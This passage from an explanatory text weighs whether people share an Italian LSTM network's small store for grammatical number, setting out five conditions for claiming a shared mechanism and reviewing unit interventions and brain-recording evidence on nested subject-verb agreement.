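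Their advice and the agreement experiments suggest five conditions. A claim of a shared mechanism becomes stronger with each condition it meets. The table applies them to the claim that people, like the Italian LSTM, have a small store for grammatical number.

| Condition | Evidence on nested agreement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Several interactions match | A mismatch harms the inner verb more in both short and long sentences, but the predicted effect of length did not appear in people. | Partly |
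| The predictions came before the human data | Lakretz and colleagues derived both predictions from the network's units, though only one held. | Yes |
| The result survives changes of seed, training text and scoring | Similar units developed in 19 of 20 Italian networks. In short nested sentences, the English LSTM had more trouble with the outer verb. The comparison with people used only winner-takes-all scoring. | Partly |
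| Interventions show what causes the model's errors | Removing a few units disrupts agreement in sentences with one subject and one attractor. For nested sentences, the main evidence is recordings of the units. | Partly |
| Human evidence other than errors agrees | The experiment's main results are error rates, and related brain recordings suggest a difference. | No |

The first condition makes coincidence less likely. If chance determined the direction of each interaction, a model would match people on one interaction half the time, but on all five of five independent interactions only about 3% of the time. The two matches in the table are not independent, because short and long nested sentences share most of their structure.

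Making predictions in advance prevents researchers from adjusting the explanation to fit the result. Changing the random seed, training text and scoring rule shows whether the match depends on one particular network or rule. Von der Malsburg and Padó show why this is necessary. Their eleven transformers agreed on prepositional phrases but gave conflicting predictions for relative clauses, so a conclusion about relative clauses based on just one of them would have depended on the model chosen.

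Even if a claim meets the first three conditions, the model and people could still make similar errors through different mechanisms. RoBERTa failed in the same two nested conditions as the English LSTM, even though it has no LSTM memory cells. The remaining conditions require evidence about what happens inside the model and inside people.

A researcher could test the network more directly by overwriting the number in its long-range units with that of "girl" as it reads "The sons that the girl next to the fathers". If the small store causes the errors, the network should then choose the right inner verb but start getting the outer one wrong. If it doesn't get better at choosing the inner verb, the small store doesn't fully explain the errors.

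### Looking for the store in the brain

Lakretz and colleagues argue that networks provide more detailed predictions about brain activity than psychological theories do. If people had a store for grammatical number like the network's, brain recordings should contain a signal that differs between "son" and "sons" and lasts until the outer verb. In long nested sentences, the signal for the number of "girl" should weaken or disappear when "fathers" arrives. Researchers could test both predictions by training a classifier on the recordings, as they did with the network's units.

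The network also stores grammatical number in a few specialised units, separately from most information about meaning. Lakretz and colleagues relate this to an old debate about whether the brain handles grammar and meaning separately. An influential brain-imaging study from 1999 located grammar and meaning in different parts of the left frontal lobe, but a later attempt to replicate it failed. Recent studies suggest that the two share one system, so there is no settled finding about the brain to compare the network with.

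Zacharopoulos, Dehaene and Lakretz (2022), in *Disentangling Hierarchical and Sequential Computations during Sentence Processing*, compared language models with people, using magnetoencephalography to measure the magnetic fields produced by people's brain activity. They tested violations of expectations based on either the neighbouring word or the structure of the sentence. The models responded to both kinds of violation, but people's brains responded only to violations of structure.

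This counts against the idea that people share the network's division of labour, in which short-range units follow the most recent noun. But the experiment did not test the inner verb of nested sentences, and it could have missed a weak response to neighbouring words.

Matching brain data wouldn't by itself show a shared mechanism either. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* discusses a case in which models that build sentence structure and models that only associate words in sequence could both predict the same brain response. Brain recordings made while people read nested sentences would be most useful where the theories disagree. For example, when the subjects mismatch and the inner verb is correct, the network's mechanism predicts a response to an unexpected verb, while the account in which readers search memory only after a clash predicts none.
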